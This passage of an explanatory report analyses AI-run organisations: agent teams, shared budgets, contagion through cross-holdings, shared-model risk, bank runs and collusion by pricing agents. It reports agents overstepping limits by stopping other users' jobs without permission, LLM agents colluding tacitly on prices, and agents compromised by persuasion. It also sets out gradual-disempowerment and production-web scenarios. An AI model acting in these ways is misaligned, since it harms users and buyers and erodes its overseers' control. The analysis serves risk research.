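Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. These three behaviours account for 84% of the gap across the five models, but the researchers only observed them, so the behaviours may not have caused the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender, the behaviours accounted for 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

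Reviewing each other's work or sharing a group chat did not reliably help the teams. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document on the safety of the whole system and to make one programmer safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code.

The finding probably also applies to an organisation where one agent values investments, another approves them and a third pays. Between organisations, the same gap could leave a circle of cross-holdings unnoticed. An agent might check more carefully when its own treasury is at risk, which it wasn't in the experiment. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models. The remedy is hard to copy across separately owned companies, because no safety lead has authority over all of them.

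### Sharing a budget

The nine agents in those teams had a common goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different user and all drew on a scarce resource. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models, and compared a single coordinator acting for everyone with teams whose agents could message one another. The table gives results for three of the settings as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

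| What the users shared | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| A queue for testing and merging code | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent placing the order, but that agent often had not read it in time. When the researchers blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged.

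The computing budget is the closest of the four to a shared treasury. Groups of 4 to 16 agents, acting for researchers, had more work than the budget could cover, so some jobs had to wait. As the groups grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a group could do well while harming a user who had not agreed to the interference. Adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value raised the scores of the Claude teams of four and eight above the coordinator's.

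These results apply most directly to copies of an agent that share one wallet, or to several agents spending from a DAO's treasury. They apply less well to organisations with separate treasuries, which would have to buy computing time. Price would then determine whose job ran, without a coordinator or a lead. But what a buyer will pay depends on its wealth as well as the job's urgency, so a rich agent's trivial job would run before a poor agent's urgent one.

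### An economy that sells to itself

The most pessimistic argument about agent-run economies is that their companies could come to serve one another instead of people. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. In one, companies that automate their management become faster than their rivals. Automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from other companies. Their boards can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. The firms keep expanding production and eventually use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

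*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that also covers culture and government. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and payments for labour about 60%, with some overlap because people spend their wages. Companies therefore need people both as customers and as workers. If AI replaces the workers, people have less to spend, and firms earn more by selling to other AI-run firms. Investors then move their capital to the firms that do this because the returns are better.

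The argument has a mild and a severe version. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a falling share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs.

Hadfield and Koh describe an economic model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they wear out, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from ordinary ones. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all activity is AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. Better inspection could prevent this, because the result depends on buyers being unable to identify the mutants.

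The production web and the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment* both assume that AI-run organisations come to sell mainly to one another. Ordinary trade between businesses still depends on consumers. A mine sells ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a carmaker, but all three need somebody to buy the car. For the argument to work, the chain has to end in something other than consumption, most obviously investment, as when the steel is used to build more mines.

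Selection by reinvestment is consistent with economic accounting even when carried almost to its limit, where firms invest nearly all output and people consume little of it. Suppose an economy's final output is $100, of which people consume $70 and firms invest $30. If consumption falls to $10 and investment rises to $90, total sales are still $100.

A production web could do without human customers only if it included the suppliers of its chips, electricity, buildings and raw materials. Otherwise it would eventually run out of money paying them. The AI-run shops tested so far are nowhere near that point, since they buy their models, stock and premises from companies outside any such network. The first signs that a web could do without human customers would probably appear in the supplying industries, not in shops run by agents.

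### Would people still own it?

One reply is that reinvested profit still belongs to someone. If a company grows from $1 million to $10 million without paying a dividend, its owner is $9 million richer and can sell shares to buy a house. An agent that does what its owner wants could automate everything, trade mostly with other agents and reinvest for years, and still pay out when the owner asked. People would remain the final source of demand because they would spend what they owned. On this view, a production web could harm people only if its agents had stopped serving their owners, and the remedy would be to align each agent better.

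The reply is persuasive but incomplete, because owners can lose their influence gradually even if every agent obeys. Suppose the owners of two rival companies each hold a weekly meeting to review their agent's decisions. If one owner cancels the meeting and that company's agent becomes faster, the other owner has a reason to cancel too. Both owners might prefer that the two companies keep their meetings, but a company that kept them alone would be at a disadvantage.

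Cross-holdings weaken control in another way. If company A owns 60% of company B, and B owns 60% of A, human shareholders directly own 40% of each. They still eventually receive all the profits the companies pay out, but if each company's agent votes its stake, the agents can outvote the human shareholders in both companies. People who live on wages and own no shares receive none of these profits, and many token holders have no claim on a treasury.

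### Competition and cheaper coordination

Another reply is that competition punishes agents that behave badly. A shop that cheats its customers loses them, and a fund that picks poor investments has less to invest. The arithmetic experiment partly supports this, because agents in the market that rewarded accuracy changed their behaviour. But competition can only reward what buyers notice and care about. If the buyers are agents that take the first offer, it will reward speed, and if they do not care whether a river is polluted, it will not discourage pollution. The reply is therefore strongest where people are still the customers.

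Agent economies could also bring benefits. Bansal and colleagues note that businesses often don't list everything they can provide, so customers have to phone to find out. Agents could ask hundreds of detailed questions at almost no cost. Hadfield and Koh expect that cheaper searching and better-informed buyers could make sellers compete harder on price.

Small borrowers might benefit in a similar way. If it costs a bank $500 to assess an application, a $2,000 loan that earns $200 in interest is not worth considering. An agent that could assess the application for $2 would make such loans possible, provided enough borrowers repaid.

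The server experiment shows that sharing information can help a group even when its members crowd together. Telling agents running on GPT-6 Luna about a successful request cut missed deadlines from 34% to 14%, but the agents still left some capacity unused.

### Would people push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a gradual trend may branch, reverse or end in open conflict.

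This is a good reason to doubt any forecast that simply extends a growth curve. A country where wages were collapsing while automated companies grew would probably see strikes, new taxes and new political parties long before human consumption approached zero. However, Jedlička does not show that such resistance would succeed, or that the conflict would be less harmful than the trend it interrupted. Much would depend on whether people could still reach the capital. A government can tax a company with a registered owner and a bank account, but would find it much harder to tax a fund whose treasury is held in a smart contract and whose owners nobody can identify.

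## How would a failure spread from one organisation to the rest?

If an AI-controlled organisation loses money, any organisation that owns part of it loses money too. Many organisations can also fail at once because they run on the same foundation model, and harmful instructions can spread from agent to agent.

### Losses that travel through ownership

*Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2014) models organisations that own parts of one another. Each has some outside assets, such as cash or a business, and may also hold stakes in the others. If an organisation's value falls below a threshold, it fails and suddenly loses more value. The paper's 2012 version gives the example of an airline that can't pay for fuel, so its planes stand idle and it loses bookings. A shop that couldn't pay for its foundation model would be in much the same position.

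Suppose the shop, the fund and the data seller each have $100,000 of outside assets. The fund owns 30% of the shop, the data seller owns 30% of the fund, and the shop owns 30% of the data seller. People outside the ring own the other 70% of each. The total value V of an organisation's shares is then

V = its outside assets + 0.3 × V of the organisation it partly owns.

All three are alike at the start, so V is 100,000/0.7, or about $142,900. Their balance sheets add up to about $429,000, although the ring contains only $300,000 of outside assets. To avoid this double counting, the model values each organisation by the part that outside holders own, which is 70% of V, or $100,000.

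Solving the three equations shows who bears a loss. For every dollar the shop loses, its own outside holders lose 72 cents, the fund's lose 22 cents and the data seller's lose 6 cents. For a network of any shape, the same calculation is

v = Ĉ(I − C)⁻¹(p − b).

Here v lists the values to outside holders, C the cross-holdings, Ĉ the shares that outsiders own, p the outside assets and b the costs of any failures. I is the identity matrix.

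Now the shop loses $60,000. Suppose that an organisation fails if its value to outside holders drops below $86,000, and that failing costs it another $40,000. The table shows how the three values change, in thousands of dollars.

| Event | Shop | Fund | Data seller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | All three are sound |
| Shop loses 60 | 56.8 | 87.1 | 96.1 | Shop fails |
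| Shop loses 40 more | 28.1 | 78.4 | 93.5 | Fund fails |
| Fund loses 40 | 25.5 | 49.6 | 84.9 | Data seller fails |
| Data seller loses 40 | 16.8 | 47.1 | 56.1 | Nobody is left to fail |

The total loss is $180,000, made up of the shop's original $60,000 loss and $40,000 for each of the three failures. The fund survived the original loss and failed only because of the extra cost of the shop's failure. Without the cross-holdings, the shop would have failed alone and the total loss would have been $100,000.

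The same links help if organisations can survive with less. If they failed only below $50,000, the shop would still fail without the links, because it would have only $40,000 left. With the links it has $56,800, so no organisation fails and the loss stays at $60,000.

The size of the first loss matters as well. With the failure line back at $86,000, the shop's loss has these effects:

| Shop's first loss | Failures without links | Failures with links |
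|---|---|---|
| Up to $14,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $14,000 to $19,500 | 1 | 0 |
| $19,500 to $24,900 | 1 | 1 |
| $24,900 to $42,900 | 1 | 2 |
| $42,900 to $60,000 | 1 | 3 |

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that dense connections make a financial system more stable when shocks are small but spread the damage when shocks are large enough. A network of AI-controlled organisations could likewise survive many small losses because of its links, and so look safe, until a large loss spread through those same links and brought it down.

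### How realistic is the ring?

The result depends heavily on the cost of failing. Elliott and colleagues cite an estimate that default costs a firm an average of 21.7% of the market value of its assets, about half the figure in the example. If each failure in the ring cost $21,700, the shop's $60,000 loss would still cause the fund to fail, but the data seller would survive with about $90,000. The total loss would be $103,400.

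A failure threshold of $86,000 is also high. It might suit a fund whose lender seizes its collateral after a 14% fall, but a shop with no debts could lose most of its assets and keep trading as long as it could pay its hosting and model bills.

Tokens fit the model less well than shares do. The model assumes that the owner of 30% of an organisation has a claim on 30% of its value, but many tokens carry no claim on the treasury. The cross-holdings researchers have found between agent treasuries were also mostly small.

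### Does adding links make things worse?

How a failure spreads depends on how the organisations are linked. If ten organisations each own 3% of a shop, its failure costs each of them much less than it would cost a single owner of 30%, but the ten stakes connect the shop to more of the network. Elliott and colleagues find that the danger is greatest when organisations have enough partners for failures to travel far but still depend heavily on each one.

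When members own a larger total share of one another, each organisation depends less on its own assets and more on the others. This makes a first failure less likely but lets a failure spread more easily.

Elliott and colleagues simulated networks of a few large organisations surrounded by many small ones. When the large organisations were weakly linked to each other, the failure of a small one stayed contained. It spread widely when those links were moderately strong, and less widely when they were very strong. An agent network built around a few big funds would have roughly this structure.

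The survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) contrasts financial losses, which more connections can help contain, with disease, where more contacts only ever increase the spread. Compromised agents behave more like a disease. A network that reduces its financial risk by giving every agent many small trading partners could therefore make it easier for harmful instructions to spread.

### Who would pay for a rescue?

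A small, well-timed payment can stop a cascade. Once the shop has failed, a gift of about $10,600 would keep the fund just above its failure line and prevent the remaining $80,000 of losses. *Characterization of Invariance, Periodic Solutions and Optimization of Dynamic Financial Networks* (2025) studies how to find the smallest cash injection that limits this kind of contagion. In practice, the rescuer would have to know about the whole ring and act before the fund failed.

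The data seller has a reason to pay for the rescue itself. If it gave the fund $11,600, its outside holders would have about $87,700 instead of $56,100. The rescue would have to be a gift or a deal on terms that favour the fund. Elliott and colleagues show that swapping assets at fair prices can't make the weakest organisation safer against every small change in asset prices.

But the prospect of a rescue gives organisations a reason to become more fragile. In an example from the paper's *Online Appendix* (2014), two organisations each own half of the other, and each is worth 10. The second fails if its value is below 11, and failure costs it 6. If it fails, the first is worth 8 and the second 6. If the first gives it 1 to prevent the failure, they are worth 9 and 11, so the first gains by paying and the second ends up with more than its original 10.

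If the second organisation can choose its own failure cost and failure line from a range of options, it does best with a cost of 10 and a line of 13, because the first organisation then has to give it 3 to prevent the failure. With a line of 10, the second organisation would need no help.

An AI agent instructed to maximise one treasury might find the same strategy, for example by arranging for all its debts to fall due at once. Nobody has tested whether agents do this. Telling each agent to protect its own organisation is unlikely to prevent it, because both organisations in the example are doing exactly that.

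### When everyone depends on the same model

Spreading money across many organisations protects an investor only if they don't all lose money together. Suppose each of N agents has a monthly loss with standard deviation s, and the losses of any two agents have correlation r. The variance of the average loss is

r s² + (1 − r) s²/N.

The second part shrinks towards zero as the number of agents grows, but the first part, the shared correlation times the individual variance, does not.

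Suppose the standard deviation of each agent's loss is $1,000. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss is $100 for 100 agents and $10 for 10,000. If the correlation between their losses is 0.25, it is $507 for 100 agents and still $500 for 10,000. Adding more agents can never make the network safer than four independent ones. For a correlation of r, the limit is 1/r independent agents, so even a correlation of 0.01 makes an enormous network no safer than 100 independent agents.

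*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies this idea to agents that share a foundation model. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the views are their own. They chose their numbers to illustrate the theory, not to describe real agents.

One simulation calculates how much money per agent would cover recoverable financial losses in 99% of cases. An agent on its own needs $2,245. In a group of 256 independent agents, each needs only $153, because their losses rarely coincide. If the 256 agents share a model, each needs $782, which is still less than an agent needs on its own but about five times as much as in the independent group.

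Losses can be high in the worst periods even when the average is low. In another example, a shared fault has a 3% chance of occurring in any period and makes every agent lose 1 unit. Agents also lose an average of 0.15 units each from separate causes, so the average loss per agent over all periods is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. In the worst 5% of periods, the shared fault is present in three out of five, so the average loss per agent is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. Adding agents does not lower that figure, and a reserve equal to the overall average would cover less than a quarter of it.

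Links between the organisations can't help much when they all lose money at once. In the ring, a $15,000 loss at the shop alone causes no failures, because the other two absorb part of it. If a faulty model update costs each of the three $15,000, each falls to $85,000 and they all fail.

Larger simulations in the *Online Appendix* gave similar results. They involve 100 organisations, each with three links on average and 40% of its value held by other members. Elliott and colleagues reduced the assets of one organisation and gave each of the others some chance of suffering the same reduction. Even when that chance was low, the result of a fairly small shock was very uncertain, and a large number of organisations often failed.

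### How alike are agents on one model?

The correlation between failures is crucial, but nobody has measured it for real AI-controlled organisations. Nagaraj and Lee call this kind of estimation a largely unsolved problem, since an operator's entire history may contain one fleet-wide failure or none. Figures from calm periods could be badly misleading, because two agents on the same model may make unrelated mistakes for months and then fail together when someone finds a flaw in the model.

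Agents that run on the same model can still have different instructions, data and tools, which should make their errors less alike. Using several models would help more, but only against faults that the models don't share.

It may also be hard to find out who depends on what. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes a supply chain in which one company trains a model, others adapt it and another uses the result. Suppliers may not know about a weakness or may keep it confidential, and some risks appear only when several suppliers' products work together. The shop and the fund could buy software from two companies without realising that both products run on the same model.

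### When one agent compromises another

An agent is compromised when an attacker, or a harmful instruction hidden in its data, makes it serve a purpose its principal never approved. Whether the problem spreads depends on how many other agents each compromised agent goes on to compromise.

A failure can spread across a large network only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. This average is called R. Suppose each compromised agent sends a harmful instruction to ten others, and each recipient follows it with a probability of 15%. R is then 1.5. If the probability were 5%, R would be 0.5, and the expected total would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or two agents including the first.

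Above that threshold, an outbreak in a large random network reaches a share S of the agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−RS).

S is 58% when R is 1.5 and 80% when R is 2. S is also the chance that a single compromised agent starts a large outbreak, since otherwise the infection happens to die out early. A network with R at 1.5 would therefore escape a large outbreak about four times in ten, which could easily give its operators false confidence.

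Nagaraj and Lee point out that agents can infect each other by persuasion as well as by technical means, such as stolen passwords or a shared tool. In an attack by persuasion, a compromised agent asks another to do something and makes the request look authorised. The second agent then acts with its own legitimate permissions, so the usual technical defences may never detect the attack.

If each infected agent infects an average of 0.8 others by technical means and 0.4 by persuasion, the reproduction number (R) is 1.2 and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the network. A security team that tested only for technical attacks would measure an R of 0.8 and conclude that the network was safe.

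Adding the two figures assumes that an agent which gives in to persuasion can then infect others in both ways. If it can only pass the request on, the failure keeps spreading only if one of the figures is above 1 by itself. Neither is in this example, so the network would be safe. Nagaraj and Lee think an agent that gives in can usually infect others in both ways when agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often to write something that other agents will read.

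There is little direct evidence on how easily agents persuade each other. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment in which Hansen and Lee swapped the colours of a trading signal, so that red meant good news and green meant bad. The agents could still read the same probabilities in full, but about a quarter of their decisions became outright errors. This shows that presentation can mislead an agent, but not that a request from another agent would.

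### What dividing the network does

One defence is to divide agents into groups that cannot contact each other. Nagaraj and Lee analyse this in two chapters, with different results. In the second chapter, an outbreak with R at 2 would reach 80% of an undivided network but only 20% if the operator split the network into four groups, because the outbreak couldn't leave the group where it began. In the third, the same split would cut R from 2 to 0.5, and the outbreak would die out.

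The difference comes from how each chapter treats the severed links. The second chapter's formula keeps each agent's number of contacts the same, as if the agent replaced lost suppliers with new ones in its own group. The third chapter removes the links without replacing them. Agents that depend on trade would probably look for new suppliers, so the 20% figure seems the safer guide.

If agents do find new suppliers, an attacker who compromises one agent in every group can still get around the division. A division can also fail if it blocks technical access but still lets agents send messages across groups.

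The third chapter also looks at how quickly incidents build up. Suppose ten incidents a month start on their own, and every incident, including those set off by others, sets off 0.8 more on average. The total is then 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50 a month. If each sets off 0.95 more, the total is 200. A network close to the threshold can therefore go from manageable to overwhelmed after a small change in how its agents communicate.

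### How much damage a compromised agent does

Nagaraj and Lee's first chapter adapts a formula that banks use for loan losses. Expected harm is roughly the probability that an agent takes a harmful action, times the severity of the harm, times how far it reaches. If the probability is h at each step, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

In one simulation, a task has 12 steps. Under normal conditions, the chance of a financially harmful action is 0.4% per step, or about 5% over the whole task. Under attack, it rises to 18% per step, or 91% over the whole task. The attack also cuts the reversible share of the harm from 85% to 25% and makes the action reach two and a half times as far.

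Since an attack worsens all of these at once, multiplying their separate averages understates the expected loss. In the simulation, that method gives $838 per task, but the true figure is $1,775. Attacks affect only 3% of tasks but account for 98% of the worst 1% of outcomes, so an organisation that judged its risk from weeks without an attack would miss almost all of them.

Some harm can't be undone, such as the loss from a final payment on a blockchain. Nagaraj and Lee argue that in these cases, checking for mistakes and reversing them is no substitute for making the harmful action impossible, for instance by denying the agent the authority to make large payments. Their argument depends largely on the assumption that reviewers can't catch an irreversible action in time. They acknowledge that review reduces the risk to the extent that it can block such actions.

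Their third chapter gives another reason to limit the size of a single loss. Without a limit, one of their worst-case measures of risk is infinite under a distribution in which enormous losses are rare but possible. The estimate kept jumping between about 14 and 90 as they enlarged the simulation. With a limit, it settled at 2.7.

### Agents that copy one another

The harm agents cause can also rise and fall together because they react to each other. If each agent adds 60% of the others' average harm to its own, the effect of any shared shock grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5.

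Nagaraj and Lee show that agents could share a risk even if they run on different models, because copying each other more under stress would make them behave alike. In their example, agents copy 10% of the others' behaviour in normal periods and 60% in bad ones, which occur 3% of the time. The average loss is 0.17 overall but 0.29 in the worst 5% of periods.

The increase under stress is a conjecture, and existing evidence on copying is mildly reassuring. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals in an earlier version. However, the models copied more when instructed to maximise profit, which is what the principal of an agent-run fund would probably ask for.

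### Would AI investors start a run?

Copying is most dangerous when the people who leave first get the best deal. Suppose 100 investors each have $1,000 in a fund that lets them withdraw at any time. Its assets will be worth 5% more next year, but selling them quickly would raise only 80 cents on the dollar.

If ten investors withdraw, the fund has to sell $12,500 of assets to pay them $10,000. The other 90 will have about $1,021 each next year, so they are right to stay. If 50 withdraw, those who stay will have only $788 each. If 80 withdraw, nothing is left for the last 20. A sound fund can therefore collapse because each investor expects the others to leave.

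*Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), a Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview with the researcher Sophia Kazinnik, describes an experiment with this kind of choice. Kazinnik and her co-author replaced a mutual fund's investors with two types of AI. One used Q-learning, in which a program tries actions repeatedly and favours those that have worked well. The other was a language model that read a description of the situation and reasoned about what to do.

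The Q-learning agents tended to withdraw too early, especially when the fund's prospects were uncertain. Because staying in sometimes paid nothing, they wrongly learned that it was generally a bad choice. They also tended to act together, which made large runs more likely.

The language models' decisions were closer to what economic theory recommends, and they also differed more from one another. In the same situation, some models withdrew and others stayed invested, because each made its own prediction of what the others would do. These differences make a fund's withdrawals harder to predict but a sudden run less likely.

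This is some evidence that agents on similar models don't always do the same thing. But in the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, all 16 agents in every group chose the same server when they saw the same figures. One server was plainly bigger in that experiment, whereas the fund's investors had to guess what others were thinking. Agents may therefore disagree while a fund's prospects are unclear, then all leave at once when bad news makes them clear.

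### Could the losses reach banks?

A bank that has lent to agent-run organisations loses money if they fail. Banks borrow most of the money they lend, so even a small percentage loss can make one insolvent. A bank with $100 million of assets and $8 million of its own capital becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than 8% of their value.

Banks that haven't lent to an agent can also suffer if they hold the same assets as organisations that have to sell in a hurry. *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios* (2012) models how failures spread between banks through shared assets. When banks diversify only a little, they have too few assets in common for a shock to travel. When they diversify more, failures can spread through the whole system. When they diversify a great deal, the system becomes safe again because each bank can withstand a fall in a few of its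 assets. More borrowing makes the system less stable. Under some conditions in the model, contagion is rare but brings down the whole system when it occurs.

Agent-run funds could harm banks by selling assets only if they held a lot of something that banks also own or accept as collateral. A fund that sold other agents' tokens would mostly hurt the other holders of those tokens. A fund with large holdings of company shares or government bonds would be a bigger concern.

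### Stablecoins and households

Agents often pay in the stablecoin USDC, and a network of them might keep much of its money in USDC too. Circle, which issues USDC, backs it with bank deposits and short-term government debt. If a very large network cashed in its USDC all at once, Circle would have to withdraw deposits and sell debt quickly.

Agents account for far too little of the stablecoin market for this. All stablecoins together were worth about $300 billion in October 2025. x402 reported $24 million in payments over 30 days in mid-2026, which is less than 0.01% of that total. The amount agents hold may be smaller still, because the same dollar can pay for many purchases.

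For now, trouble is more likely to spread from stablecoins to agents than the other way round. In March 2023, Circle revealed that $3.3 billion of the reserves behind its stablecoin, USDC, were in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC fell below 90 cents before the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits and the price recovered. Every organisation with its treasury in USDC would have been hit at the same time, and one with bills to pay that weekend might have had to accept the loss.

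Households have already lost money on agent tokens. In the data from *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, the losing wallets lost an average of about $4,200, though the method may overstate this. Such losses can be serious for a family, but they were not systemic in the financial sense.

### Why the exposure can look small or large

Ordinary finance has little money exposed to the agent-run funds and shops described so far, and few outsiders would notice if they all closed. Independent x402 trade on Base came to at most $20.3 million over about ten months, and even ai16z's treasury peaked at about $23 million.

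The potential spread of a failure looks much larger when measured by shared technology. Banks and ordinary companies also use foundation models from a few large suppliers, so a serious fault in a popular model could disrupt them even if no AI-controlled organisation failed first. This risk would exist even if agents never invested in one another, so it is a poor argument against funding links in particular. However, it could cause a network to lose its customers, its bank and its own agents' services in the same week.

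How much a network had borrowed would be a better warning sign than its size. A $1 billion network that had raised all its money by selling tokens could lose everything without costing a bank anything, as long as the buyers had not borrowed to buy the tokens. If it had borrowed $900 million from banks, a fall of just over 10% in its assets would leave it unable to repay the banks in full.

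## Would organisations that fund one another stop competing?

Suppose the fund that owns a fifth of the invoicing shop also buys a fifth of the shop's closest rival. If the shop cuts its price to win the rival's customers, the fund gains on one stake and loses on the other, and both shops end up charging less. The fund would therefore prefer that the two shops not compete for each other's customers.

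Competition between the shops could weaken in several ways. They could explicitly agree on what each will charge or which customers each will avoid. They could also collude tacitly, keeping prices above the competitive level without any agreement because each expects its rival to answer a price cut with another. Common ownership, where the same investor holds stakes in competing firms, changes what is profitable for a firm's owners even if the firms never communicate. A cross-holding between two rivals has much the same effect.

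A funding link directly creates only common ownership or a cross-holding. It can also help the shops collude, for instance if the fund shows each shop the other's price plans.

### What a stake in a rival does to output

In a simple model, two shops sell the same product and each chooses how many units to sell. The margin on each unit (its price minus its cost) starts at $120 and falls by $1 for every unit the two shops sell. If they sell q₁ and q₂ units, the margin is 120 − q₁ − q₂, and each shop's profit is the margin times the number of units it sells.

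Now let each shop give weight w to the other's profit. The first shop maximises

q₁(120 − q₁ − q₂) + w q₂(120 − q₁ − q₂).

Selling slightly more changes this sum at the rate 120 − 2q₁ − q₂ − wq₂, so the shop stops expanding when that rate reaches zero. The shops are alike, so both sell the same amount q, which gives

q = 120/(3 + w) and margin = 120(1 + w)/(3 + w).

| Weight on the rival's profit | Total output | Margin | Profit of each shop |
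|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | $40 | $1,600 |
| 0.2 | 75 | $45 | $1,688 |
| 0.5 | 69 | $51 | $1,763 |
| 1 | 60 | $60 | $1,800 |

At w = 1 the two shops behave like a monopoly. They don't need to communicate or make an agreement to do this, because each chooses the output that suits it best.

The weight w depends on who owns the shops and who makes their decisions. If each shop owns 20% of the other, w is 0.2. With a common investor, w depends on how much say the investor has. A common assumption, from O'Brien and Salop's *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000), is that a firm weights its owners' interests in proportion to their votes. If a different founder owns 80% of each shop and the fund owns 20% of both, w is 0.2²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.06, and the margin rises only from $40 to $41.50. But if the fund still owns 20% of each shop and its agent makes the decisions for both,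 w is 1, because a dollar of profit at either shop is worth the same 20 cents to the fund.

The effect of a stake in a rival also depends on how similar the products are. If they are identical and every customer goes to the cheaper shop, a shop can win the whole market by cutting its price by a cent. With w at 0.5, sharing the market equally is worth 75% of the total profit to a shop (its own half plus half of the rival's half), while undercutting is worth almost 100%. The shops would therefore keep undercutting each other until the price fell to cost. Invoicing programs differ enough that some customers would stay with the more expensive one, so a stake in the rival would probably raise prices somewhat.

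### Does this happen among human-run firms?

Economists disagree about how large the effect is. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu's *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) estimated that US air fares were about 3% to 7% higher because airlines shared investors. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone re-examined the airline data in 2022 and found no such effect. They traced the link with fares to the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, rather than to the ownership figures. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals in 2021 and found that prices were more consistent with firms maximising their own profits than with firms taking account of their shareholders' other investments.

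Much of the dispute is about how an investor would influence prices. An index fund that owns 7% of each of two airlines rarely tells either one what to charge. Antón, Ederer and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the influence is indirect, because firms with shared owners tie their managers' pay less closely to performance, which gives the managers less reason to compete hard.

An AI-controlled organisation might not need such a route. A human manager may never think about what else the shareholders own, but an agent instructed to maximise the value of a treasury would have to count any shares the treasury holds in a rival. A fund that writes the instructions for the new shops it funds would also have far more control over them than an index fund has over the companies it invests in. These are reasons to expect a larger effect than among airlines, but they are not based on measurements.

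The argument is weaker for tokens that carry no claim on a shop's profits. The holder of such a token has a reason to protect those profits only if the token's price rises and falls with them.

### Holding prices up without an agreement

Tacit collusion works through the fear of retaliation. Suppose the two shops own no stake in each other but both hold their output at 30, so that each earns $1,800 a month. A shop that raises its output to 45 earns $2,025 that month. If its rival then returns permanently to ordinary competition, both earn $1,600 a month from then on. Raising output therefore gains the shop $225 once and loses it $200 in every later month. The shop can expect to earn at least as much by keeping its output at 30 if it thinks there is at least a 53% chance each month that the two will still be competing in the next.

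Cross-holdings have two opposite effects on this calculation. If each shop owns 20% of the other and counts a fifth of its rival's profit as its own, it gains only $144 by abandoning collusion, because doing so hurts its own investment. But retaliation now costs it only $135 a month, because ordinary competition between part-owners is less intense. The threshold falls only from 53% to 52%. In this example, the stakes raise prices under ordinary competition but do little to help tacit collusion.

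The best-known experiment on software and tacit collusion is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. They used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the mutual fund experiment, to set prices for two sellers of slightly different products. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs' profits were on average about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With four sellers, the figure fell to 56%. When the researchers forced one of the two programs to cut its price, the other cut too, and both returned to high prices within a few rounds.

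Researchers still dispute whether this was strategy or poor learning. Hadfield and Koh describe research in which forcing such programs to explore more pushes prices towards the competitive level, suggesting that they collude because they explore too little. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, though buyers pay the high price either way.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran the experiment with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds with instructions to maximise long-run profit. They could see past prices and keep short notes for themselves, but could not communicate with each other. Prices soon rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far they rose. The agents' notes included concerns about starting a price war.

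### Does it help if the sellers use different models?

Rivals in a real network might run on different foundation models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers running on the cheapest models from four providers, with reasoning set to the minimum. The product cost $1 to make, the competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, each in 20 runs of 200 rounds.

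When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents earned 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made, Gemini agents 72%, DeepSeek agents 24% and GPT agents none. The GPT agents earned no extra profit because they raised prices above the monopoly level and lost customers, not because they competed. This was bad for both buyers and sellers.

Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. Markets with Gemini agents were more collusive than expected from the single-model results, because Gemini opened with the highest price. Only the market with one seller from each provider was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini profited less from the high prices than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and took more of the sales.

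In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic that differences between sellers can limit collusion. They mostly used the open model DeepSeek-R1, and varied the number of agents and the instructions and information they had.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents told to maximise long-run profit | 22% |
| Three such agents | 36% |
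| Four such agents | 11% |
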